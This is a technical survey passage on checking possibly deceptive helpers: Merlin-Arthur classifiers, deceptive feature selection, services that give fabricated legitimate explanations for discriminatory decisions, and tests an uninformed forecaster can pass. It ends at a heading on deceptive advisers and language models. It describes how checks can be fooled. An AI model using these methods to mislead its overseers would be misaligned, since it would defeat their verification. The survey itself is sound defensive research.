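A feature with precision q leaves an uncertainty of H_b(q) about the class. Because H_b is concave, these uncertainties average at most H_b(p). With equally common classes and p = 95%, the features provide at least 0.71 bits of information about the class. With p = 50%, as in the sea and sky example, the bound is zero.

An observer can rarely measure p directly, because a feature large enough to be informative seldom occurs in two photos of the same dataset. The observer can use completeness and soundness instead. If Morgana finds a misleading feature whenever one exists, Merlin's features completely determine the class among the photos on which the observer fails with neither helper. When one of these photos shows a boat, the observer answers "boat" to the feature that Merlin shows. If a photo of an island contained the same feature,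 Morgana could show it and fool the observer, so the island photo would not be in this group.

It's tempting to conclude that p is high whenever few photos are set aside. But those few photos may contain nearly all the features.

### A dataset with fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset that, with 99 kinds of fish and 99 kinds of fruit, looks like this:

| | Class A | Class B |
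|---|---|---|
| 99 photos | One fish each, all of different kinds | One fruit each, all of different kinds |
| 1 photo | All 99 fruits | All 99 fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can. The observer is then right about 99 photos in each class, and Morgana can fool it only on the two crowded photos, so completeness and soundness are both 99%. Yet each kind of fish appears in exactly one photo of each class, so every feature has a precision of 50% and gives no information about the class.

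The cause is asymmetric feature correlation, written κ. The fish are spread over many photos in class A but concentrated in a single photo in class B. For a set F of features, only the photos that contain at least one of them count. The ratio for a feature z in F is the share of these photos in the other class that contain z, divided by the share in its own class that do. For a fish, this is 1 divided by 1/99, or 99. Each photo's score is the highest ratio among the features from F that it contains. κ is the largest average score within a class, over both classes and all sets F, which here is 99.

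κ can't exceed the number of features in a single photo. If features are patches of a fixed size, that is roughly the number of pixels. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, it can be exponentially large.

### When Morgana is weaker than Merlin

A real Morgana won't find every misleading feature. The relative success rate α compares Morgana with Merlin on photos that contain a feature Merlin uses to convince the observer of a boat. It is Morgana's success rate at convincing the observer that island photos show a boat, divided by Merlin's success rate on boat photos. The paper calculates this ratio for both classes and uses the lower value. Morgana only needs to be about as good as Merlin at finding the features that Merlin uses.

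This can fail badly. Suppose the inputs are lists of a thousand numbers. In class A, all but fifty are zero, and the fifty add up to a certain 100-digit total. Each of these lists has a partner in class B that contains the same fifty numbers but no zeros. Merlin shows the fifty for class A and any fifty-one nonzero numbers for class B. The observer answers A if the numbers add up to the total and B if there are fifty-one of them, and is always right. But the fifty numbers appear in one list of each class, so they aren't evidence for class A. To fool the observer with a class B list, Morgana would have to find those fifty among about 10⁸⁵ possible selections, and the general problem is NP-hard.

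### The bound

Let B be how many times more common the larger class is than the smaller. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

p ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

With equally common classes, the argument goes as follows:

1. Collect all the features with which Merlin convinces the observer of a boat. By completeness, at least a share 1 − ε_c of boat photos contain one.
2. Morgana could use any of these features that appear in island photos, and would succeed at least α times as often as Merlin. Since Morgana rarely succeeds, the share of island photos that contain one is at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)) times the share of boat photos that do.
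3. A single feature can be less informative than the whole collection, but on average by a factor of at most κ. Multiplying by κ gives a ratio t for the individual features.
4. A ratio of t means that a photo with the feature is in the wrong class with probability t/(1 + t). Adding ε_c for the photos on which Merlin fails gives the bound.

In the fish and fruit example, with α = 1, the bound is 49%, just below the true value of 50%. With κ = 1 and the same error rates, the bound would be 98%. Halving Morgana's effectiveness weakens the bound as much as doubling κ does.

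Earlier analyses of such games assumed that features occur independently of each other, or that training reaches a perfect strategy. This bound needs neither assumption, because κ accounts for correlations between features and the error rates are those the helpers actually achieve, which a developer can measure after stopping training at any point. But the guarantee also depends on κ and α, which nobody can yet measure for realistic data.

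*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives a reason to hope that κ matters little in practice. Even if Merlin and the observer collude, finding the least informative features that keep completeness and soundness high is NP-hard. The proof starts from the hard problem of choosing k points in a graph with as many lines between them as possible. Each point becomes a photo outside the class, and each line becomes a deceptive feature that appears in two photos inside the class and in the two outside photos for its ends. The colluders can compromise only k outside photos without violating the soundness requirement, so they need k points with many lines between them.

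Under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of features. For a million features, that factor is only about six, ignoring constants. The result also concerns the hardest datasets, and in others the code can be obvious, as it is for fish and fruit. Wäldchen warns that the result does not yet rule out deception.

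### Census records and handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin and an observer could secretly discriminate by sex. Using US census records, they trained the observer to accept only men, using a single feature that Merlin showed it for each person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. When training ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and the observer learned to infer sex from which feature it was shown. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. Merlin stopped when the penalty was almost three times as large, but completeness fell to 45%, close to chance.

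Standard explanation methods did worse. For each of six common methods, the researchers trained an ordinary network that predicted sex with over 98% accuracy while the method gave the sex feature little weight.

The main experiment used census records without marital status or family relationship. When both were included, the pair hid the sex feature and still reached a completeness of 71%, mostly by showing the relationship feature. This agrees with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. Somebody still has to decide whether using relationship amounts to discrimination.

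The other dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which the observer had to tell 2 from 4 or 6 from 9 using a limited number of pixels. Small sets of pixels recur across these images, so the researchers could estimate the precision directly. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was always above the bound, which they calculated assuming that neither κ nor 1/α is large. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but far below it when Merlin could show only a few, partly because the observer then tended to give up on one of the digits. In a test with five digits and no Morgana, Merlin and the observer kept their error low using uninformative features.

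### Larger images

Selecting pixels works poorly on larger datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) therefore translates each image into concepts before the game starts. For natural images, it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts. For CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, another program supplies the concepts and the helpers select 12.

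| Dataset | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | Accuracy of an ordinary image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.87% | 65.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100% | 98.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from the concepts themselves, since a network that used concepts without any game reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet. The observer also has to trust the program that produces the concepts. High soundness is of little use without completeness. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version had a soundness of 96% but was right only 15% of the time.

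Turan and colleagues use the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound, because they can't estimate κ or α and the same selection of concepts rarely occurs twice. On ImageNet, the bound would be useless even if κ and α were both 1. Each class makes up a thousandth of the images, so the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to it is only 0.011 bits. For a class with 67% completeness, the bound on p is at most 67%. H_b(0.67) is about 0.91 bits, so the guaranteed information is less than zero. For CLEVR-Hans3, the guarantee would be about 0.83 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty, if its three classes are equally common and equally easy to recognise.

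Another test used images with a shortcut, such as grey cubes that accompany one class in training but not in the final test. When every training image of CLEVR-Hans3 had the shortcut, the method scored 94.2% on the final test, while an ordinary network using the same concepts scored 95.0%. When 105 training images lacked the shortcut, the method scored 97.1% and the ordinary network 94.8%. Morgana can exploit a misleading feature only if it appears in at least one training image of the wrong class.

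### Explanations of decisions already made

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, the observer decides from the evidence it sees. A bank that refuses a loan, by contrast, decides first and explains afterwards, and nothing forces it to give the real reason. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a service to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their shoes.

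They divide a person's features into legitimate and forbidden ones. A service is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision. An explanation is a condition that the person meets and that supposedly always leads to the decision they received. The person can check that they meet the condition and that it fits their decision, but not that it leads to the same decision for everyone else who meets it.

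The service can therefore decide by any rule it likes, then justify the decision with a made-up legitimate rule that gives the same result for this person. It can always find such a rule. If every legitimate rule is paired with its exact opposite, one rule in each pair gives the required decision, so half of all legitimate rules would work. For a decision tree, the service only has to delete every question about a forbidden feature and keep the branch that the person followed.

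An observer who sees only one explanation can't detect this any better than by guessing, because an honest service that really used the invented rule would have given the same decision and explanation.

Suppose the bouncer refuses a 62-year-old "because you are in disguise" but admits a 49-year-old who matches in every legitimate feature, including the disguise. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. A legitimate service never produces one, so finding one is enough to show that the service discriminates. Every discriminating service has at least one such pair, but an observer may have to search all possible inputs to find it.

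The proof uses only the two decisions, not the explanations. But a broad explanation gives the observer more to test, so a careful liar would give narrow ones. For example, if the bouncer says that nobody in white shoes gets in, admitting anyone in white shoes refutes the explanation, whatever else they are wearing.

To see how often such pairs occur, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They replaced forbidden features in test records with those of other customers and counted how often the network's decision changed. From these rates one can calculate how many pairs an observer has to try for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one:

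| Features replaced | Decisions changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

(The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.) Replacing one forbidden feature with a random value changed 8.09% of decisions, but the service might detect that such records are artificial.

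Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user would find the attack practically impossible to detect. That is reasonable for a rejected loan applicant, but an auditor with query access could easily try 107 pairs. Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a service accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another, and everyone it accepts from the second group would also have been accepted as a member of the first. Then 10% of all pairs are incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough. A rule that affects only one person in 10,000 would take about 46,000 pairs.

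These numbers also depend on the service being a fixed helper. An adaptive one could recognise the second record as a copy of the first and repeat its decision, or block anyone who asks too many questions. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, as researchers did with 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing. Separate accounts are harder to recognise as a test, but real customers seldom match in every legitimate feature, so somebody would still have to construct the pairs.

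## Telling an expert forecaster from an uninformed one

Forecasts are hard to check because the observer sees only what happened, not the true probability. If a helper says there is a 25% chance of rain tomorrow and it rains, the helper may still have been right. The observer therefore has to judge a long series of forecasts together.

Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, having seen the weather so far. The weather follows some process, which gives the true chance of rain on each day after any given history. (Economists call the process Nature and often treat it as a player in a game.) An informed forecaster knows the process and announces its probabilities. An uninformed forecaster knows nothing about it, but does know how the observer will test the forecasts, and may choose them at random. A test is a rule that takes n forecasts and n outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail".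 Fortnow and Vohra use two definitions:

- A test **passes the truth** with probability 1 − ε if an informed forecaster passes it with at least that probability, whatever the process is.
- A forecaster **ignorantly passes** a test with probability 1 − ε if, for every possible sequence of outcomes, the forecaster's own random choices lead to a pass with at least that probability.

A test passes the truth if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass it, which is a form of completeness. The test isn't sound if a forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities can also pass, because the observer could then have predicted the verdict before the first day and learns nothing from it.

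### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p, and r(p) the share of those days on which it rained. After t days, the calibration score is the sum of (r(p) − p)² × n(p)/t over all the forecasts used, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) mentions that Philip Tetlock used this standard to assess political pundits. Optimists among them gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, but only 15% came true.

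Calibration does not measure how informative a forecast is. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration score that approaches zero, and so does one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. A third who alternates between 10% and 90% is far more useful than the first, but has a worse score of 0.01.

A forecaster can also do well on such measures without knowing anything. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, begin with a test that only compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. An uninformed forecaster can pass it by keeping a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive and 50% when it is zero. The total never moves more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days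 the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

Guaranteeing calibration requires random choices. For any deterministic method, there is a sequence in which it rains on exactly the days with a forecast below 50%, giving the method a calibration score of at least 0.25. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence. In a later survey, they prove a slightly weaker version using a game in which Nature chooses t outcomes and the forecaster chooses a forecasting rule to keep the expected score low.

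Suppose Nature had to reveal its probability of choosing each sequence. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and forecast the nearest multiple of 1/k, which gives an expected score of at most 1/k if t is much larger than k³. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference in a game like this which player has to reveal its probabilities. So the forecaster has a single random strategy that keeps the expected score within the same bound against every sequence.

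Stricter versions of calibration don't solve the problem. If the weather keeps repeating two dry days and then two rainy days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, although it always rains after two dry days. An observer could add checks for days that follow two dry ones and for other patterns, but Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an uninformed forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable collection of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out. Forecasts that pass all these checks on past weather may still predict tomorrow's weather poorly.

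### Sandroni's theorem

In 2003 Sandroni proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass any finite test that reliably passes an expert. If a test decides after a fixed number of days and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with probability 1 − ε, then some forecaster who knows nothing about them can also pass it with probability 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes.

The argument again uses a game. Nature chooses a process, the forecaster chooses a forecasting rule, and the forecaster wins by passing the test. If Nature chooses at random between several processes, the result is itself a process, just as tossing a coin to decide between a wet year and a dry year is one way of generating weather. A forecaster who knew Nature's probabilities could announce the correct forecasts for this combined process, and would pass with probability at least 1 − ε because the test passes correct forecasts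 that often. The minimax theorem then gives a random strategy that does as well without knowing Nature's probabilities.

The simplest example is a one-day test that may fail an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time. It can't fail a forecast of 50% on either outcome, because if 50% were the true probability, an informed forecaster would say so and fail half the time. Anyone can therefore pass by saying 50%. Over five days, a constant forecast of 50% gives each sequence of outcomes a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, so the test may fail this forecast on one sequence, such as five days of rain. An uninformed forecaster may then need a cleverer strategy, and the theorem guarantees that one exists.

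Keeping the test secret helps only partly. If the forecaster knows the probabilities with which the observer picks its test, choosing at random amounts to one more test that passes the truth. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy has a guaranteed chance of passing every possible test, so a forecaster who can't anticipate the observer's choice is in a weaker position. Checking that forecasts are consistent with one another, as researchers have done with language models, doesn't get around the theorem, because forecasts derived from any process are consistent, even if the process is the wrong one.

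More data doesn't help by itself either. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the theorem to tests with no time limit, provided that each rejection happens on a specific day and depends only on the forecasts and outcomes up to then. The uninformed forecaster can pass with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε.

### Fooling a test can require factoring

Sandroni's theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that anybody could compute it. Fortnow and Vohra first consider an observer with somewhat more computing time than the forecaster. The observer runs the forecaster's program in advance and builds a sequence by choosing, for each day, an outcome that the program gives a probability of at most 50%. After 20 days, the program assigns the whole sequence a probability of less than one in a million.

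The test fails a forecaster only if the special sequence occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below ε. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because a sequence with a true probability below ε rarely occurs. But if the process always produces the special sequence, the slower program always fails. The observer can run many programs in turn to build one sequence on which every forecaster with a given time limit eventually fails.

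Their factoring test needs very little computing time. It treats the outcomes as the binary digits of a number m followed by a list of prime factors:

1. If the list is not the correct factorisation of m, with the largest prime first, the forecaster passes.
2. If it is correct, the test multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the digits of the list, one after another. The result, q, is the forecaster's probability for the factorisation, given m.
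3. The forecaster fails if q is below ε, and otherwise passes.

An informed forecaster passes the test with probability greater than 1 − ε because each m has only one correct factorisation in this order. If the true probability of that factorisation is at least ε, the forecaster can't fail. If it is lower, the forecaster fails only when that factorisation comes up, which happens with probability less than ε.

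Suppose an uninformed forecaster could pass for every sequence of outcomes. For the outcomes that encode 8,051 followed by its factors, 97 and 83, it would have to give the digits of 97 and 83 a combined probability of at least ε after seeing only 8,051. Anyone could then use it to factor a number. They would feed it the number's digits, draw the next digit at random according to its forecast, feed that digit back in, and repeat until the list of factors was complete. Each attempt produces the factors with probability at least ε. With ε = 5%, 59 attempts have at least a 95% chance of producing them, and multiplying the results of each attempt shows whether it succeeded. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary computer.

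Fortnow and Vohra strengthen this result with interactive proofs. In their second test, the outcomes encode a claim from a PSPACE-complete problem, followed by a prover's messages and a checker's random choices. A forecaster fails if the checker would accept the conversation and the forecaster had treated each random choice as hard to predict but given the prover's messages a combined probability of at most 1/n. For nearly all random choices, only one set of prover's messages leads the checker to accept a true claim, so an informed forecaster rarely fails. An uninformed forecaster that always passed could supply the prover's messages, and so could solve every problem in PSPACE.

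### An efficient forecaster who knows nothing

In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm implements Nature, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass any complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

Fortnow and Vohra point out that their factoring test still works if the process just draws two large primes at random and outputs their product followed by the primes. A polynomial-time algorithm can do that, so the difference doesn't arise because they allow very complicated processes. A forecaster who passed would still be able to factor such products on average, which would break many codes in use.

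This process is easy to run because the algorithm keeps the primes in memory while it outputs their product. It is hard to forecast because a forecaster who has seen only the product must factor it to compute the correct probabilities for the next digits, even with a copy of the algorithm. If factoring is hard on average, Chung and colleagues' theorem can hold only when an informed forecaster could compute the correct probabilities from past outcomes in polynomial time. An algorithm that has no hidden memory and computes each day's chance of rain from the public record meets that condition.

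If every forecaster had to stop after n² steps, a polynomial-time process could produce Fortnow and Vohra's special sequence, and every forecaster would fail. The uninformed forecaster in Chung and colleagues' theorem therefore needs a time limit that can grow with those of the process and the test.

*Learning with Simulators* (2026) has a similar trade-off in online learning. Its learner doesn't know the process that generates the data, but does know a limit on the process's running time. The learner runs in time polynomial in that limit and uses a universal simulator that approximately covers every process within the limit.

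Fortnow and Vohra's conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting seems too strong. Their tests defeat an efficient forecaster only if the outcomes contain something that is hard to compute from the record, such as the factors of a large number. If correct weather forecasts require only moderate computation, Chung and colleagues' theorem applies, and limits on computing power don't help the observer.

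### Forecasts for days that never come

Another way to avoid Sandroni's theorem is to ask for more than daily forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, require the forecaster to submit a complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for every possible history. Almost none of these histories will occur.

The observer lists infinitely many sequences so that every finite history has a continuation on the list. For example, the list could contain all sequences in which it eventually stops raining for good. For each k and the sequence in position i, the observer finds a day by which the theory gives a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) to weather that has followed the sequence so far but will depart from it later. For each k, these probabilities add up to at most 1/2ᵏ. The theory fails if the actual weather isn't on the list but, for every k, follows one of the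 listed sequences up to the day chosen for that sequence and k. If the theory is true, the chance of this happening for k = 10 is less than one in a thousand, and since it must happen for every k, the chance of the theory failing is zero.

However an uninformed forecaster randomizes its choice of theory, it is certain to fail on some sequences. These sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but the observer can't infer from this how likely they are. Olszewski and Sandroni also note that, for any test that passes the truth and any finite list of processes, an uninformed forecaster can choose theories at random so that it will almost certainly pass if one of the listed processes generates the data.

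The test also needs an infinite record, and many forecasters can't supply a complete theory. Someone who claims to know the chance of rain tomorrow may not claim to know already what the chance would be after every possible sequence of weather next year.

### What the observer already knows

Suppose the observer knows that the chance of rain is the same every day and independent of earlier weather. It can then require the forecaster to name that chance on the first day, and pass the forecaster if the number is within five percentage points of the share of rainy days after 738 days. By Hoeffding's inequality, an informed forecaster will pass at least 95% of the time. An uninformed forecaster has to guess. If the true chance could be 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, then for any way of guessing, there is at least one of these values for which the forecaster has at most about a one in ten chance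 of passing.

This observer hardly needs the forecaster, because after 738 days it can work out the answer itself. Olszewski and Sandroni make the same objection to assuming that the process belongs to such a simple class. A wider class may bring the problem back, because Sandroni's argument applies to any class that contains all mixtures of its members and is closed, which means it contains the limits of its processes.

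*A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) studies exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Every such process is equivalent to drawing a chance of rain once from some distribution and using it every day. The informed forecaster knows the distribution but not the chance that was drawn. With any finite record, an uninformed forecaster can still pass. With an infinite record, the observer can work out the chance exactly from the share of rainy days, and can infer from the forecasts the distribution that the forecaster claims to know. The observer can then apply a test like the one for complete theories, using only daily forecasts.

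So the observer needs both the restriction and the infinite record. Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that without a restriction on the process, even an infinite series of daily forecasts isn't enough. The theorem excludes some exotic tests that exist only under the axiom of choice. It's surprising that a finite record fails here, since the observer can use one to estimate the chance of rain to any precision. Sandroni and Shmaya present their test mainly to show that the impossibility result has limits.

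Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, considers an observer with a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possible processes. The observer makes its own forecasts by updating this prior each day. The expert passes if two conditions hold:

1. In the long run, the expert's forecasts keep giving the observed weather a higher probability than the observer's own forecasts do.
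2. The squared differences between the two sets of forecasts add up to infinity.

Without condition 2, an uninformed forecaster could disagree until it was ahead by luck and then copy the observer forever. Condition 2 forces it to keep disagreeing, which the observer expects will make it fall behind. Suppose an uninformed forecaster differs from the observer by at least ten percentage points every day. Stewart's proof implies that its chance of being ahead after 1,000 days is below 0.7%, if the observer's prior is right. In the long run, an uninformed forecaster passes with probability zero.

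An informed forecaster can fail the test if the observer quickly learns the correct probabilities without help, but then the observer loses little by rejecting the forecaster. The need for a suitable prior is a more serious limitation. If the observer thinks that one of two processes generates the weather, each with probability one half, no test can work well, because an uninformed forecaster can pick one of the two and be right half the time. Also, the guarantee against uninformed forecasters holds only on average over the prior, so an observer with a badly wrong prior can't rely on it.

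### Two forecasters

A tester without a prior can instead compare two forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of the two is informed. The test reaches any desired precision within a fixed time and does not require forecasts for events that did not occur.

Such a test can work because false forecasts rarely give the observed outcomes a much higher probability than true ones do. If one forecaster knows the process, there is at most a 5% chance that the other's forecasts will ever give the observed outcomes a probability 20 times as high as the first's do. An uninformed forecaster can do about as well only by making forecasts close to the informed one's, and then it matters less which of them the observer follows.

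The test assumes that one of the two forecasters is informed, much as debate relies on one of its helpers being honest. Olszewski and Sandroni objected that two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even if the observer has unlimited data. An observer can use a comparison to learn which of two forecasters is better, but not whether either of them is informed.

### Paying forecasters who are willing to take a risk

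An observer might instead offer a contract that only an informed forecaster would accept. Paying a fee and imposing a penalty if a test rejects the forecasts won't achieve this if Sandroni's theorem or its extension covers the test. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 and an informed forecaster fails the test at most 5% of the time. Its expected penalty is at most $50, so it will accept a fee slightly above that. An uninformed forecaster can keep its risk of failing about as low, whatever the weather, so it will accept too, even if it judges every offer by the worst case.

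Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, pay each forecaster its own Brier score minus a rival's, plus a small bonus. The Brier score rewards a forecaster on average for announcing the true probabilities, so an informed forecaster can't expect to lose to any rival and expects at least the bonus. An uninformed forecaster has to consider that the rival may be informed.

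Suppose an uninformed forecaster thinks that the chance of rain could be either 20% or 80%. If it says 50% and the rival announces the true probability, its expected score is 0.18 below the rival's. No other strategy does better in the worst case. With a bonus of 0.10, it faces an expected loss of 0.08 and declines the contract. The contract needs only one day's weather, but the bonus must be less than a quarter of the squared distance between the two plausible forecasts, which is 0.18 here. Barreras and Riascos set it at half the squared distance, or 0.36, which is too high because a forecaster who said 50% would still expect a profit of 0.18.

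The contract also relies on uninformed forecasters being extremely cautious and fearing that a rival is informed. If two uninformed forecasters give the same forecast, both collect the bonus.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines expertise as the ability to find things out. It cites evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that people who revised their forecasts more often became more accurate over time, although their initial forecasts were no better than other people's. In the paper's model, an expert can pay for a study after accepting the contract, but an uninformed forecaster can't.

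A contract screens if every expert is willing to accept it and an uninformed forecaster would decline it under at least one belief about the outcome. No contract does this if learning is impossible. The proposed contract pays the forecaster a fee u. The forecaster names the outcome it considers least likely and pays a penalty d if that outcome occurs.

Suppose a treatment will either succeed or fail. Under one model it succeeds with probability 3/4, and under the other it fails with probability 3/4. A pilot study costs $10 and points to the right model three times out of four. The fee is $95 and the penalty is $200. An uninformed forecaster who considers the models equally likely pays the penalty half the time, so it expects to lose $5 and declines. An expert who starts with the same belief runs the study and names the outcome that is less likely given the result. That outcome occurs with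 probability 3/8, so the expected penalty is $75. The expert therefore expects to make 95 − 75 − 10 = $10 and accepts.

But an uninformed forecaster declines only if it puts the chance of success between 47.5% and 52.5%. One that puts it at 70% expects to pay an average penalty of $60, so it accepts. The observer can widen the range by raising the penalty to $1,000 and the fee to $385. Every expert still expects at least to break even, and an uninformed forecaster now declines if it puts the chance of success between 38.5% and 61.5%. For this study, raising the penalty further can't extend the range beyond 37.5% to 62.5%.

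Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract experts and also make uninformed forecasters decline it regardless of their beliefs. An uninformed forecaster might already hold any belief that an expert could reach by learning, so if uninformed forecasters would always decline, experts would too. A contract can therefore deter people who know they are uninformed, but not people who are confidently wrong, who may be the more dangerous advisers.

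The observer also has to know roughly how much a study costs and how much it helps. Under any fixed contract, if the study costs too much, the expert has no reason to run it and is then no different from an uninformed forecaster. The contract still works if uninformed forecasters can learn a little, as long as experts can reduce their risk of the penalty sufficiently more than uninformed forecasters can.

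### Being fooled without being harmed

An observer who only wants to make good decisions may not need to know which forecaster is informed. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya construct a test that a true theory is guaranteed to pass. A false theory can also pass, but only if adopting it would not leave the observer much worse off than keeping the theory it started with.

Comparing likelihoods makes this possible. Suppose an observer follows a forecaster until the observer's own forecasts would have given the observed weather 20 times the probability that the forecaster's did. If the forecaster is informed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. Logarithmic loss, a standard measure of forecast error, is −log p when an event given probability p occurs. While the observer is still following the forecaster, the forecaster's total loss can exceed that of the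 observer's own forecasts by at most log 20, or about 3. Over 1,000 days, that averages 0.003 per day. An uninformed forecaster can keep being followed forever by copying the observer's forecasts, but the observer then does no worse than it would have done using its own.

The test compares advice with the observer's initial theory, so an observer who starts with a terrible theory is protected only against advice that is substantially worse. Echenique and Shmaya also consider a society of decision-makers who start with different theories and each use such a test. In some cases the society collectively rejects most theories, including true ones, while in others it accepts the true theories and rejects the false ones.

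### Predictions that no available test can tell from reality

Researchers who study expert testing regard a forecaster who passes every test without knowing the process as a cheat. Dwork and colleagues aim for such a forecaster, a program whose predictions can't be refuted by any test the observer can run.

Let i be a person drawn from a population, o\* the person's real outcome, and õ a made-up outcome drawn according to the program's prediction. The program is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, up to ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

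|Pr[A(i, o\*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

So no test in the class has a distinguishing advantage above ε. Suppose half of a medical board's patients come from hospital A, where 80% survive, and half from hospital B, where 40% do. A program that predicts 60% for everyone is calibrated overall. But a test that returns 1 only for hospital A patients who survived would return 1 on 40% of real outcomes and 30% of outcomes simulated from the program's predictions, an advantage of 0.10.

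That failure also shows how to improve the program, by raising its predictions for hospital A. Dwork and colleagues build indistinguishable programs by repeatedly finding a test that can tell the predictions from reality and adjusting the predictions in the direction the test indicates. Each adjustment brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a certain amount, so the process stops after on the order of 1/ε² steps, however complicated reality is.

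The guarantee depends on what the board can see. If it sees only patients and outcomes, then to pass, the program needs roughly the right average prediction in every group that the tests can identify, a condition called multi-accuracy. Suppose the program predicts 100% for half of hospital A's patients and 60% for the other half, when all of them really have an 80% chance. If no test can distinguish the two halves, the program passes.

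Once the board also sees the predictions, it can count the patients who died despite a prediction of 100%. They make up 5% of all real cases and none of the made-up ones. To pass such tests, the program must be multi-calibrated, meaning calibrated within each group. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that for a finite list of N such tests, a learner needs a sample on the order of log(N)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For a million tests and ε = 0.05, that is about 5,500 people if the constant is 1.

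With query access, a test that needs little computation can require a program to do much more. Dwork and colleagues give an example with networks of acquaintances, where outcomes depend on how many groups of j people all know one another. To check the program's answer for groups of four, a test queries it for the number of groups of three among each person's acquaintances, adds up the answers and divides by four. It can check the answers for groups of three in the same way, and so on down to a problem the test can solve without the program. A program that passes all these tests has to solve the hardest problem in the series. Because the program may be wrong about a few networks, the tests also use random queries to correct its answers, as an observer can for linear functions.

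If the board can also read the program's code, and its tests may take longer for longer programs, an indistinguishable program still exists. But the bound on its size then grows doubly exponentially as ε shrinks.

Indistinguishability also differs from passing a test. A forecaster tries to pass as often as possible, while a program is indistinguishable only if the test returns each result about as often on its output as on real data. Suppose a test compares survival in two groups and returns 1 more often the closer the two rates are. If the real rates differ, a program that treats the groups alike will get a 1 too often, so the test distinguishes its output from real data. Sandroni's forecaster only has to pass as often as an informed forecaster would under the process that makes passing hardest, which may not be the process that generates the data.

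Dwork and colleagues also considered requiring that the predictions themselves be indistinguishable from the true probabilities. Only a program whose predictions are close to the true probabilities could pass even very simple tests of this, and no observer sees those probabilities.

An indistinguishable program may stop passing when the board learns more about the patients. Similarly, a genome can uniquely identify nearly anyone, but a bank can't tell from it whether that person will repay a loan. If the bank adds payment histories, it may find large errors in a program that had passed every earlier test. The developer can then resume adjusting the existing program. The limit on the total number of steps still applies, so new information can expose significant errors only a limited number of times.

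## Experiments with possibly deceptive advisers and language models

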